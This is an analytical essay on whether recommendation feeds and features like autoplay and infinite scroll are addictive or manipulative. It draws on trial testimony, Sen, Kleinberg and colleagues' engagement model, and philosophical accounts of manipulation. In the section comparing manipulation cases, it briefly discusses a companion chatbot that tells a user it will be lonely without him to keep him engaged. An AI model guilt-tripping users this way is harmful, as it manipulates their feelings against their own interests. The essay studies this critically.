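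Dropping a target may change less than it seems to. YouTube still ranks videos by expected watch time, and in 2025 Meta was still reporting extra time on Facebook to its investors. Good intentions also prove less than the executives implied. In testimony for a separate trial in New Mexico, Zuckerberg rejected the claim that Facebook and Instagram are addictive, saying "That's not what we're trying to do" (Lee, 2026). He may well have been sincere, but A/B testing can produce a compulsive product without anyone intending it.

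Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a better argument, that decisions which make money at the expense of people's well-being are bad for the company in the long run. Facebook's experiment with notifications supports him, since sending more of them lowered engagement over a year. But the argument works only for harms that users notice and blame on the app, and a teenager who sleeps badly may blame school instead.

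All of these witnesses had a financial interest in the answer. Mosseri has received more than $45 million since joining the company in 2008, according to Rolling Stone India, and Lanier told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with his company's share price.

### Books, television and "excessive" use

When the European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, Patrick Grady of ITIF objected to the proposal's definition of addictive features. He argued that defining features as addictive because they lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use may also cover "a whole swath of engaging media, from books to television". He accused the Commission of confusing addiction with attention and engagement. ITIF describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and does not name its funders in the statement.

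This is an argument from parity, which holds that people should judge two things alike if they are alike in the respect that matters. Mosseri used it in court. The Star's *Instagram CEO denies addiction claims in landmark US trial* (2026) reports that he distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use" and said he was sure he had called himself addicted to a Netflix show after bingeing it late one night.

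Grady is right that "excessive" means little until someone says what the use exceeds. A fixed number of hours won't work as the standard, because three hours a day might comfort a housebound widower but harm a student in exam week. Mosseri himself supplied a usable standard, which lets users judge for themselves how long is too long. He defined problematic use as "someone spending more time on Instagram than they feel good about", and added that this "definitely happens" (Newsday, 2026).

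Novels can fail this standard too, and broadcast television has always started the next programme without viewers choosing it. Critics of autoplay therefore have to accept that television had a similar fault, and some would. But products can share a fault to different degrees. Crosswords and fruit machines can both keep people longer than they intended, yet governments license only fruit machines, because far more people ruin themselves playing them. Whether feeds are closer to crosswords or fruit machines depends on how many people overuse them and how badly it affects them, which their similarity to older media can't establish by itself.

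Google's lawyer, Luis Li, tried to answer that question for Kaley. The Daily Journal reports that he claimed her average autoplay time was 4 minutes and 9 seconds. It is sensible to check an accusation against the person's actual use, but an average can hide the long stretches that matter. For example, ninety-five stretches of one minute and five of an hour also average about four minutes.

### Earlier alarms about radio and comics

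In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. The psychologist Amy Orben notes in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that many parents today would be delighted to find their children listening to a radio play.

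Similar alarms go back much further. Eighteenth-century critics worried about "reading mania", and in 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. Orben describes a cycle in which the public starts to worry about a new technology, and politicians take up the concern but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from scratch, with little theory left over from the last panic. Before they can settle the matter, public concern shifts to a newer technology.

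Defenders infer that the present alarm is probably exaggerated too. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) introduces her work with a complaint about "generations of fear mongers". Orben's paper, funded by the children's charity Barnardo's and Emmanuel College, Cambridge, is more careful. By her account, the earlier panics ended because people lost interest when something newer came along, not because of evidence, so the fact that nobody now worries about radio is weak evidence that the worry was baseless.

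The choice of examples is also biased, because people tend to call an alarm a panic only after it has proved wrong. King James I of England denounced smoking in 1604 as dangerous to the lungs, with very little evidence, and epidemiologists in the 1950s showed that he was right. Defenders can fairly reply that tobacco is a drug and that alarmists have a much worse record on media, but people who compare feeds to slot machines will not accept radio as the right precedent.

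Orben herself thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology. She warns that a technology may be too entrenched to change by the time the evidence is complete, so she suggests making decisions early, monitoring the results and revising the decisions if necessary. She also wants researchers to study particular uses and groups of people, rather than asking what "social media" does to "children". The history of panics is a good reason to discount headlines and parents' worries, but not a well-run experiment on autoplay.

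### Adults who waste their own time

Suppose a retired postman watches snooker clips for six hours a day and has no wish to stop. His daughter thinks he should learn Italian. He may be wasting his time, but he has the right to spend it as he likes. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him, and most people accept something like this about adults' free time. A ban on autoplay would take away something the postman likes in order to help someone else.

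Defenders add that regulators are badly placed to choose for users. ITIF says that EU officials are "cosplaying product managers". A company can test a change on a million people before adopting it, while an official usually has to guess its effects.

But many of the people critics want to protect are more like the student who watched more episodes than he had planned. He would like help doing what he had already decided to do, so giving it does not overrule him. A default setting can help him with little inconvenience to anyone else. Somebody has to decide whether autoplay starts on or off, and either choice influences users. If it starts off, the postman can turn it on with one tap and watch his snooker as before. Mill's objection is therefore much stronger against bans than against defaults.

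Adults can reasonably be expected to make some effort, such as leaving the phone in the kitchen at night, but that doesn't excuse the company. Both can be at fault, as when a driver speeds into a bend that the council has signposted badly. The companies' lawyers argued that Kaley had turned to the apps to escape a turbulent home life. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, acknowledged that many mental health professionals believe social media addiction can exist, but said that three of Kaley's own had never diagnosed her with it. Her home life may well explain most of her unhappiness, but the apps could still have made it worse, just as drinking can make things worse for people who drink to escape an unhappy home.

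### Infinite scroll over drying paint

Some defenders of attractive products also criticise the companies that make them. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, calls Meta "a terrible company" in *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He wrote the piece after juries in California and New Mexico found against Meta. He is worried about Section 230, the American law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

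Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. It would have the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but nobody would get hooked. He concludes that these features do nothing without the posts, so a lawsuit over design is a lawsuit over speech. He quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory". If arranging posts counts as product design, so does ranking search results, filtering spam or putting a forum's newest posts first. Masnick fears that small sites would suffer along with Meta.

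The thought experiment changes only the content, so it can't show what the design does. That would require comparing different designs with the same content. Suppose people spend 40 minutes a day on an app that shows posts in pages, and 60 minutes when the same posts scroll endlessly. The endless scrolling adds 20 minutes a day, even though people would spend no time watching paint dry in either version. Similarly, slot machines that paid out nothing of value would ruin nobody, but the design of ordinary slot machines is still relevant.

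A rule can also regulate some features without regard to content. A requirement that videos wait for a tap applies whatever the video is about, and the California judge let the case proceed on the ground that it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". Ranking is harder to separate from speech, because any rule about ranking changes which posts people see. In a lawsuit, a jury that thinks posts about other girls' bodies made a girl ill will be awarding damages partly for the posts, and a cautious company will respond by removing more of them. People who care about free expression therefore have reason to prefer clear rules about features such as autoplay to lawsuits for damages.

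### Adults, children and deceptive features

The defence is strongest for an adult using a feature that does what it appears to do. Given the parity argument and the history of panics, critics need evidence that the feature makes her worse off or works against what she wants on reflection. If she is content with how she uses it, the case against paternalism is a good reason to leave her alone.

Much of this case fails for children. Mill excluded them from his principle, and a nine-year-old's refusal to give up YouTube for $50 is weak evidence that it is good for her. Parents can choose on a child's behalf, and according to ABA Journal's *YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*, Goodrow lets his own children watch a great deal. He presumably believes in the product, but parents can't see how their children would have fared with a different version of it. The history of panics is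 still relevant, since most of them were about children and the evidence was often poor, but it is less reassuring here because a child cannot accept a risk on her own behalf. The expression argument still partly applies, because children also have an interest in reading and speaking, and shutting them out of an app limits both more than switching off its autoplay does.

Almost none of this defence applies to deception. Suppose an app tells a man that his friend Anna is waiting for his reply, when Anna is asleep and hasn't written. If he opens it at once, he shows that he wants to hear from Anna, not that he wants to use the app. A novelist's cliffhanger also holds attention, but it doesn't tell the reader anything false. Stopping the company wouldn't be paternalistic, since even Mill would let a bystander hold back someone about to step onto a bridge he didn't know was unsafe. And because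 the false message is the company's own, a rule against it wouldn't punish anyone for what users post.

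## The case that the fault lies in what is measured

A third view gives less weight to companies' motives, which critics and defenders of these products debate at length. A company that wants only to please its users could still serve them badly, because it infers what they want from what they do, and people often do things they would rather not.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to the host of a party who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may be delighted, or he may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host means well each time, but he can't tell from a nearly empty bowl whether the guest wants more.

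### Sen's criticism of revealed preference

The economist Amartya Sen made the underlying criticism in *Rational Fools* (1977). He objected that economists gave each person a single ranking of the options and used it for everything. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes his list of what this ranking must do: reflect the person's interests, represent his welfare, sum up what he thinks should be done and describe what he actually chooses. Sen thought that anyone with no use for the distinctions between these things must be "a bit of a fool".

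Suppose a woman reads about a distant famine for half an hour every night. She doesn't enjoy it and it does nothing for her, but she thinks she ought to know. Sen called this kind of motive "commitment". She then spends half an hour watching strangers renovate their kitchens, which she hadn't meant to do and regrets. A company that judges by time spent will conclude that she likes the two equally. Sen wanted a richer account of preference that included "metarankings", or rankings of preference rankings. The woman might prefer to be someone who wants the news more than the kitchens, but her viewing history alone cannot show that.

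Economists can answer Sen by treating a "preference" as only a summary of someone's choices, with no claim about their mind or welfare. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, accepts that the modern theory partly escapes Sen's criticism, but thinks the criticism still holds outside consumer choice and markets. A company that uses "preference" in this limited sense can still predict clicks, but it can't cite them as evidence that users are better off. Zuckerberg's assumption that people use something more if it is valuable to them relies on the sense Sen attacked, in which a preference does involve a claim about someone's mind or welfare.

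### A user with two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the criticism into a mathematical model. They deliberately assume a company that wants to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay. Each user scrolls through a series of items, such as posts or videos, and has two decision-makers inside her. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. "System 2" is reflective and looks ahead. The model needs the following quantities:

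- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
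- *T* is the average number of items in a visit, which stands for engagement.
- *S* is the average net benefit of a visit to system 2.

If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 takes over, and the user stays only if, on reflection, they want more. The user also relies on system 2 when deciding whether to open the app, knowing that system 1 will sometimes take over once they are inside.

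A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1−*q*) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of *v̄* − *W*. In the second phase the user would like to leave but keeps going for as long as each item grabs her. That takes another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. Adding the phases together gives

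*T* = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

*S* = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*).

If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose *W* is 1. The table shows what happens when a company changes its feed in different ways.

| Feed | *v̄* | *q* | *p* | Items per visit (*T*) | Benefit (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
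| Moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Somewhat moreish, more enjoyable | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Very moreish, more enjoyable | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 0.5 |

The company sees only the column for items per visit. Making the feed interesting for longer doubles both the length of the visit, from five items to ten, and the benefit. Raising moreishness to 5/6 also doubles the length of the visit but eliminates the benefit. An A/B test on visit length would score the two changes equally.

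Whatever the numbers, if a company can change only moreishness, the feed with the longest visits leaves the user with zero benefit. As long as she still gains from visiting, the company can make the feed slightly more moreish and keep her slightly longer. Once her benefit reaches zero, any further increase makes her quit, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

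Moreishness isn't always bad, because people often enjoy what grabs them. In the last two rows, value rises with moreishness. A moderate amount leaves the user better off than the original feed did, even though she sees one more item than she wanted, but a large amount nearly ruins the visit.

Engagement can also mislead when nobody is acting on impulse. Suppose a man wants to fix a tap, and a short series of videos has *v̄* = 3 and *q* = 0.5. He watches two on average and gains 4. If a padded series has *v̄* = 1.3 and *q* = 0.9, he watches ten on average and gains only 3. He stays in control throughout, and keeps watching because he needs the next video to finish the job. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is worse for users than another available one, it must either be more moreish than that one or hold their interest for longer with less valuable items. They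 also prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best thing for users if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. Experiments on users are needed to find out how closely real feeds fit that description.

The model understates the potential for harm because, in the model, users know roughly how much good a visit will do them and so never keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off. Someone who opens an app each night expecting to spend ten minutes and spends an hour could keep returning to such a feed. The model also leaves out habits, which could make a feed harder to put down the more someone uses it.

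### What the model implies for autoplay and other features

Autoplay raises *p* because it gives system 2 fewer chances to take over. If it raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 on a channel of science lectures, the average viewer watches about 0.14 more videos. If it raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.8 on a channel of celebrity gossip, she watches about 1.7 more, an increase twelve times as large. Masnick was therefore partly right, since the effect of autoplay depends heavily on the content.

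A company could use this to learn about its own videos. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of gossip far more than viewing of science, the gossip is probably more moreish, and the company should be warier of treating time spent watching gossip as a sign of value.

A reminder to take a break works in the opposite way. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as an item that neither appeals to anyone's system 1 nor satisfies anyone's interest. Suppose one item in ten is a break. In the moreish feed from the table, the average visit falls from 9 items to about 8.1, including the breaks, and the benefit rises from 1 to about 1.9. In the original feed, where nobody has trouble leaving, the same breaks lower the benefit from 5 to about 4.4. A rule requiring breaks everywhere would help some users and mildly annoy others.

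Even the number of suggested videos matters. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of grabbing a viewer, the chance that at least one will is 47 per cent with six thumbnails and 72 per cent with twelve. More thumbnails also give system 2 a better choice, so the viewer is best served by more than one. But a company that picks the number by testing engagement will tend to show too many. There are exceptions, because a user who fears getting stuck may become choosier about staying when the menu is long.

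### Desires that people do not endorse

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2025) makes a related argument about authenticity, or being true to oneself. Brown starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as the smoker's desire not to want one. People have what Brown calls "volitional alignment" when they act on desires they endorse. The standard example of someone without it is an addict who tries to quit and fails.

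Brown imagines skipping one video and watching the next for twelve seconds. He may like videos of that kind. He may have stopped only because it was flashy, and regard it as a waste of time. He may have hated it and watched anyway, or his spouse may have started talking to him. A system with only the twelve seconds as data will treat all these cases alike and show him more of the same. Brown concludes that recommender systems foster misalignment "by design", meaning that the misalignment follows from the data they use, whether or not anyone intends it.

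He goes slightly too far in saying that second-order desires cannot be inferred from behaviour. A company can learn almost nothing from one interrupted video, but it can learn more from a thousand, especially if the user has muted some of the people who made them. Facebook also asked some users which posts they thought were bad for the world, then trained models to predict what users would say. Companies can use behaviour as evidence of what people endorse, but only after asking enough people to learn how the two are related. This is close to Sen's own conclusion that observers also need "introspection and discussion".

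*Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) also draws on Frankfurt and raises the further possibility that feeds leave people no room to form second-order desires. A system that did this would change what people want as well as measuring it wrongly.

### How hard it is to steer a feed

Users can try to correct an algorithm's recommendations by ignoring what they don't want to see more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile. In his model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold the user longest.

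One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She also loves a certain singer, whose songs keep her listening but distract her. If plenty of users are like her, they can change what the algorithm plays just by skipping the singer now and then. The case is harder when most users are happy with the singer, because the algorithm then goes on playing her to anyone who keeps listening.

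Suppose the calm music is worth *r*<sub>b</sub> = 10 to the woman each time, and the singer is worth *r*<sub>a</sub> = 8. She can accept the singer and get 8 every time, or refuse once, get nothing now and get 10 every time after that. Refusing pays only if she cares enough about later recommendations. Let γ be the weight she gives to each recommendation relative to the one before it. Her "effective horizon", which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account, is 1/(1−γ). Shirali shows that she will refuse only if

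1/(1−γ) > *r*<sub>b</sub> / (*r*<sub>b</sub> − *r*<sub>a</sub>).

Here the right-hand side is 10/2, so she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If she doesn't, she keeps accepting the singer indefinitely and gets 8 when she could have had 10. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than twenty ahead. So users can easily refuse bad recommendations, but they may put up for years with ones only slightly worse than what they want.

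A button can help. Suppose the woman can click "not now" at a small cost *c*, and that calm music holds her for a fraction *k* as long as the singer does. The horizon she needs falls to

(*r*<sub>b</sub> − *k r*<sub>a</sub> + *c*) / (*r*<sub>b</sub> − *r*<sub>a</sub>).

With *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, that is 3.25 recommendations instead of 5. The click saves effort because she no longer has to give up the singer entirely to signal her preference. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how they behave. Real users have to work out what they want and whether the button does anything, so their burden is probably heavier.

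### What to measure instead

If engagement is a poor measure of benefit, a company can look for a better one, most simply by asking users. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to find out when engagement can be trusted. A company could ask users how worthwhile a visit was and compare their answers with the visit's length. In the model, if *p* is larger than *q*, very long visits are worse than moderately long ones, because they mostly come from people failing to stop. If *q* is larger, very long visits are better. A company could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In the moreish feed, they would say they had wanted to see five items, but they would have seen nine. The company shouldn't just minimise this difference, though, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

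Controls let users give instructions directly. Brown discusses "middleware", an idea championed by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in which users choose an outside organisation, such as a group of universities, to rank their feed. He also considers recommender systems that people can talk to. Shirali's listener could ask for "only calm music until five" instead of having to refuse songs. Changing who does the ranking is not enough by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a selfless outsider will end up favouring whatever engages the user if it has only her activity to go on.

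Long-term retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, is harder to raise with tricks than the length of a visit. Suppose one user in the model has better things to do, so that *W* is 1.2 for her instead of 1. She would use the original feed but abandon the moreish one, while users with *W* = 1 would stay and scroll for longer. A company that looked only at visit length among its remaining users would think it had improved the feed. If it also counted visitors, it would see that it had lost some. But a return visit shows at most that someone expects some benefit, not how much, and people also return out of habit.

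The last option is to change the ranking score. Brown reproduces a simplified score that rewards engagement but subtracts points for the probability that a post is clickbait or low-quality news, or comes from a fake account. A company could also add the rating it expects the user to give. In the cyclist's feed described earlier, the insult beat the route guide by 1.35 to 0.55, though the user would have rated the guide 8 and the insult 3. Adding 0.2 points per rating point would put the guide ahead by 2.15 to 1.95. Someone still has to choose that weight, and at 0.15 the insult would stay on top.

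### Whether people's answers are any better

What people say they want is not very reliable either. Many say they would like to see documentaries, then leave them unwatched for a year. Some of this is snobbery, or a wish to impress whoever is asking. Brown also cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people construct some preferences only when somebody asks about them, so a survey may partly create the answer it records.

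Behaviour can even reveal something that people would not have thought to say. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending content with lesbian or bisexual themes. She probably would not have asked for these recommendations if she had written her own instructions. Brown considers this a serious drawback of giving users more control, and suggests that systems could point out such patterns and ask whether the user wants more.

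These are good reasons not to replace clicks with questionnaires, but they don't justify relying on clicks as before. The two tend to err in different ways, since people exaggerate their interest in documentaries when surveyed, while their late-night clicks exaggerate their interest in gossip. When both favour the same item, a company can be fairly confident in the result. When they conflict, it can ask a more specific question, such as "Was the last half-hour worth it?", which leaves less room for showing off than "What do you like to watch?" It can also look at what people choose when they set a limit in advance and have to keep to it.

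Many users never use the controls they already have. This could mean they are content, or that they doubt the controls work. Brown notes that the finding concerns modest options such as "see fewer posts like this", so it may not apply to a system that people can talk to.

### Whether companies already know

A more cynical objection is that companies understand the problem and profit from it. Kleinberg and colleagues thank Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube executive who later testified in Los Angeles, for his feedback on their paper, so at least one senior person in the industry knew of the argument by 2022. Facebook had already built a fix for posts that users thought bad for the world and then weakened it, a decision that poor measurement does not explain.

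An outsider watching the feed may be unable to tell a mistaken company from a greedy one. If both could change only moreishness, both would raise it to 5/6, the first because it believes that longer visits make users happier and the second because longer visits sell more advertisements. Internal documents can show which kind of company it is. A company that prolongs visits in good faith has made a mistake, but one that does so knowing that users want it to stop is more to blame. A company acting in good faith also has little incentive to commission the survey that would reveal its mistake, because it would be more to blame if it then carried on.

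Kleinberg and colleagues reply that people who blame the profit motive still need a model like theirs, because regulators have to know which practices to restrict. Whether companies are mistaken or knowingly profit also affects which remedies would work. Publishing better measures might be enough if companies were only mistaken, but if they know and profit, somebody has to make them use those measures or change how they earn their money. Charging for subscriptions would remove some of the temptation, but it wouldn't show a company that its measures were poor, so a well-meaning subscription service could still fill its users' evenings with things they regret.

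### Which self counts

Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is plausible for someone who scrolls until three in the morning and hates it, but less so for a man who loves ballroom-dancing programmes and feels guilty because his father thought them vulgar. On reflection he wants to stop watching, but he might be better off if he didn't feel that way. The model would count every dance he watches after he thinks he should stop as a pure loss, however much he enjoys it.

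Sen's criticism also applies to surveys. If no single ranking can represent someone's interests, welfare, principles and choices, then a ranking taken from surveys can't do so any more than one taken from clicks. The woman who reads about the famine would rate those evenings low if asked whether she enjoyed them and high if asked whether she had spent her time as she should. A company's choice of question therefore partly determines which of her preferences it serves.

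The company has to choose something, however, and a feed ranked by engagement already favours the self that is using the phone at that moment. Often the company does not need to choose between selves. The cyclist prefers the route guide to the insult and would also rate it higher the next day, so the company can put it first without a theory of the true self. Where the selves do disagree, the company can let the user decide and change his mind later. The man with the dancing programmes might set a limit of one a night in January, then decide in March that his father was wrong and remove the limit.

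## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

A company could know exactly what its users want on reflection and still trick them into doing it. Many people would call that manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word means. Manipulation is neither honest persuasion nor force, but plenty of influence is none of the three. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) gives the example of someone who wears a good suit to a job interview. She offers no argument and makes no threat, but she isn't manipulating the panel.

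### Five accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The person is unaware of the influence, or the manipulator has undermined the assumptions she would normally rely on to notice it. Manipulation usually exploits a weakness in how she makes decisions, and it is more worrying the more closely it is tailored to her. The paper's clearest case comes from a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper described in 2017. According to the newspaper, Facebook could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure", and advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook denied targeting advertisements in this way. If it had, few of the teenagers would have known why they were seeing a particular advertisement at that moment.

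An influence can be open in this sense even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet knows roughly who put it there and why. The picture would be a hidden influence if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to print it so that smokers would turn to drink. Guilt trips are harder for this account to explain. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there on holiday. She feels guilty and cancels. He seems to have manipulated her, although she could see what he was doing.

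The philosopher Robert Noggle sees manipulation as closer to trickery. He argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice at hand. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith isn't manipulating anyone. The model case is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless jealousy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, and he doesn't trick them into anything.

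In 2025 Noggle widened the account to include getting people to act against their better judgement. This covers a father who buys the phone while thinking he shouldn't, but not one who calmly decides that a month's peace is worth the price.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but it would be awkward. This account explains nagging and guilt trips well, but it can't explain Iago, who mostly works by deceit. Most of its supporters therefore claim only that *some* manipulation is pressure. Not all pressure is manipulative either. A builder who truthfully says he will take another job unless you decide by Friday puts you under pressure without manipulating you. In 1978 Joel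 Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only when the person applying it aims at a weakness that they think will stop the target from resisting.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, calls manipulation careless influence. A person acts manipulatively, on this account, if

1. he uses some method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and
2. he disregards whether that method shows her any reasons she may have to do so.

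On Klenk's account, someone manipulates a person if he would have used the same method even if it had shown her no reasons. He doesn't have to want her deceived or worse off. One of Klenk's examples is Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she still starts to doubt her decision not to have children.

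The obvious objection is that this definition covers far too much. A greengrocer who polishes his apples because polished apples sell, without caring whether the shine indicates anything about the fruit, would count as a manipulator. Klenk accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulative, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This saves the definition, but it means that calling a feed manipulative is no longer a criticism in itself.

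The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A nutrition label gives a shopper something to think about. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation, because it sounds better than saying that 10 per cent die, relies less on the patient's reflection.

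The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". A dentist who plays soothing music makes no appeal to patients' reflection, but few people would call the music manipulative. Susser and colleagues raise a different problem. Sunstein thinks it might be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. But if the trick is justified, the kidnapper was presumably owed no greater appeal to his reflection than he got. That appeal was therefore sufficient, and by Sunstein's own test nobody has manipulated him.

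### Six cases compared

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same examples. A film trailer uses real scenes and gives a fair idea of the film. A headline promises to reveal the town with Britain's cheapest houses but doesn't name it. A social media feed scrolls without end. An app shows a red badge for an unread message that doesn't exist. Another app infers from a woman's typing that she is feeling low, and its notification that friends have posted holiday photographs, which is true, is timed to reach her at that moment. When a man tells a chatbot that he is going to bed, it replies that it will be lonely without him.

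The table assumes that the companies chose the last five because they raise engagement, and that the staff know how they work.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest film trailer | No | No | No | Only if the studio didn't care whether it was informative | No |
| Headline that withholds the key fact | No | If it makes the answer seem more important than it is | No | Yes | Slightly |
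| Infinite scroll | Probably not | If people scroll on against their better judgement | No | Yes | Probably |
| False "unread" badge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notification timed to low mood | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that makes the user feel guilty | Only if he doesn't see what it is doing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The false badge is the easiest case to condemn. The company has told the user something false to get a tap, and a critic can object to that without choosing between theories. The badge counts as manipulation under every account except the pressure account, whose supporters don't claim that it covers every kind of manipulation.

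The notification about the photographs is true, and the woman might have been glad to see them on another day, so the objection is to its timing. Susser and colleagues considered a similar case at Uber, which sent messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" to drivers who were about to stop work. They judged that the messages were not manipulative, because they were neither hidden nor closely targeted, but could become so if Uber secretly timed them for when a driver had unpaid bills. A friend who senses that the woman is unhappy may also choose that evening to ring her. The difference is that he cares whether she has any reason to want the call, and she can probably guess why he rang.

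The accounts differ most over infinite scroll. Uber similarly lines up a driver's next trip before the current one ends, and Susser and colleagues found this not obviously manipulative, since drivers understand what is happening. Much the same reasoning applies to an endless feed. The feed fares worse under Sunstein's test, because it removes the pauses at which people might have reflected. For Klenk, the answer depends entirely on why the company chose the feature. If one company adopts endless scrolling because its users find page buttons a nuisance, and another because people stay longer, only the second is manipulating anyone, even if the two feeds are identical. People also judge remarks by their motive, which is why "You look well" can be kindness from one person and flattery from another.

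The chatbot divides the accounts in a different way. If the man believes that it will really be lonely, and it won't, the company has deceived him. If he knows that it is only software and feels guilty anyway, then nothing is hidden from him, and he is in the same position as the daughter who cancelled her holiday. (Companion apps do send farewell messages of this kind.)

The headline and the trailer are the mildest cases. Readers can see that the headline leaves out the name of the town, so it is manipulative on the trickery account only if it makes them overestimate how much they want to know. The trailer is manipulative only on the carelessness account. A studio that tests forty trailers and releases whichever sells the most tickets is careless in Klenk's sense, even if the winner is a fair guide to the film. The greengrocer's apples raise the same problem, which is a good reason not to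 rest a case against a feed on carelessness alone.

### Whether influence can be manipulative when everyone knows about it

People often feel manipulated by things they understand. Cardiff University cites a study of dark patterns whose title begins "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it". Susser and colleagues think "manipulated" is the wrong word for this. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink, and whose friends put the finest ones in front of him. They argue that his friends have coerced him if he really can't resist, and have persuaded him with bad reasons if he can resist but drinks anyway. In both cases he knew what his friends were doing and could take it into account, so the decision was his own.

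The part about coercion is unconvincing. It describes someone who gives in to coercion as understanding his situation and seeing that he has only one acceptable option. A man who hands his wallet to a robber is acting sensibly. A recovering alcoholic who takes the martini doesn't think drinking it is his only acceptable option, and may think it's the worst one available. His friends have exploited a weakness, which is much closer to what people normally mean by manipulation.

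*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same authors, suggests that many supposedly open cases of manipulation are really failed attempts at secrecy. That fits a salesman whose flattery is too obvious, but not Zaire's advertisers, who have little to hide from an expert in their own trade. Klenk also gives the example of Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours posts that stir up anger. She knows that the more radical people she follows want to provoke her, but she still comes away angrier with the left.

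Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target notices. Whether a car salesman manipulates a customer by playing on her pride would then depend on how alert she is. Regulators who accepted this view might teach the public to be more alert and leave the salesman alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by applying their account mainly to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A badge that fools most people is still a manipulative practice even if one user sees through it. This answer works well for companies that influence millions of people at once, but it doesn't help with features that work even on people who understand them.

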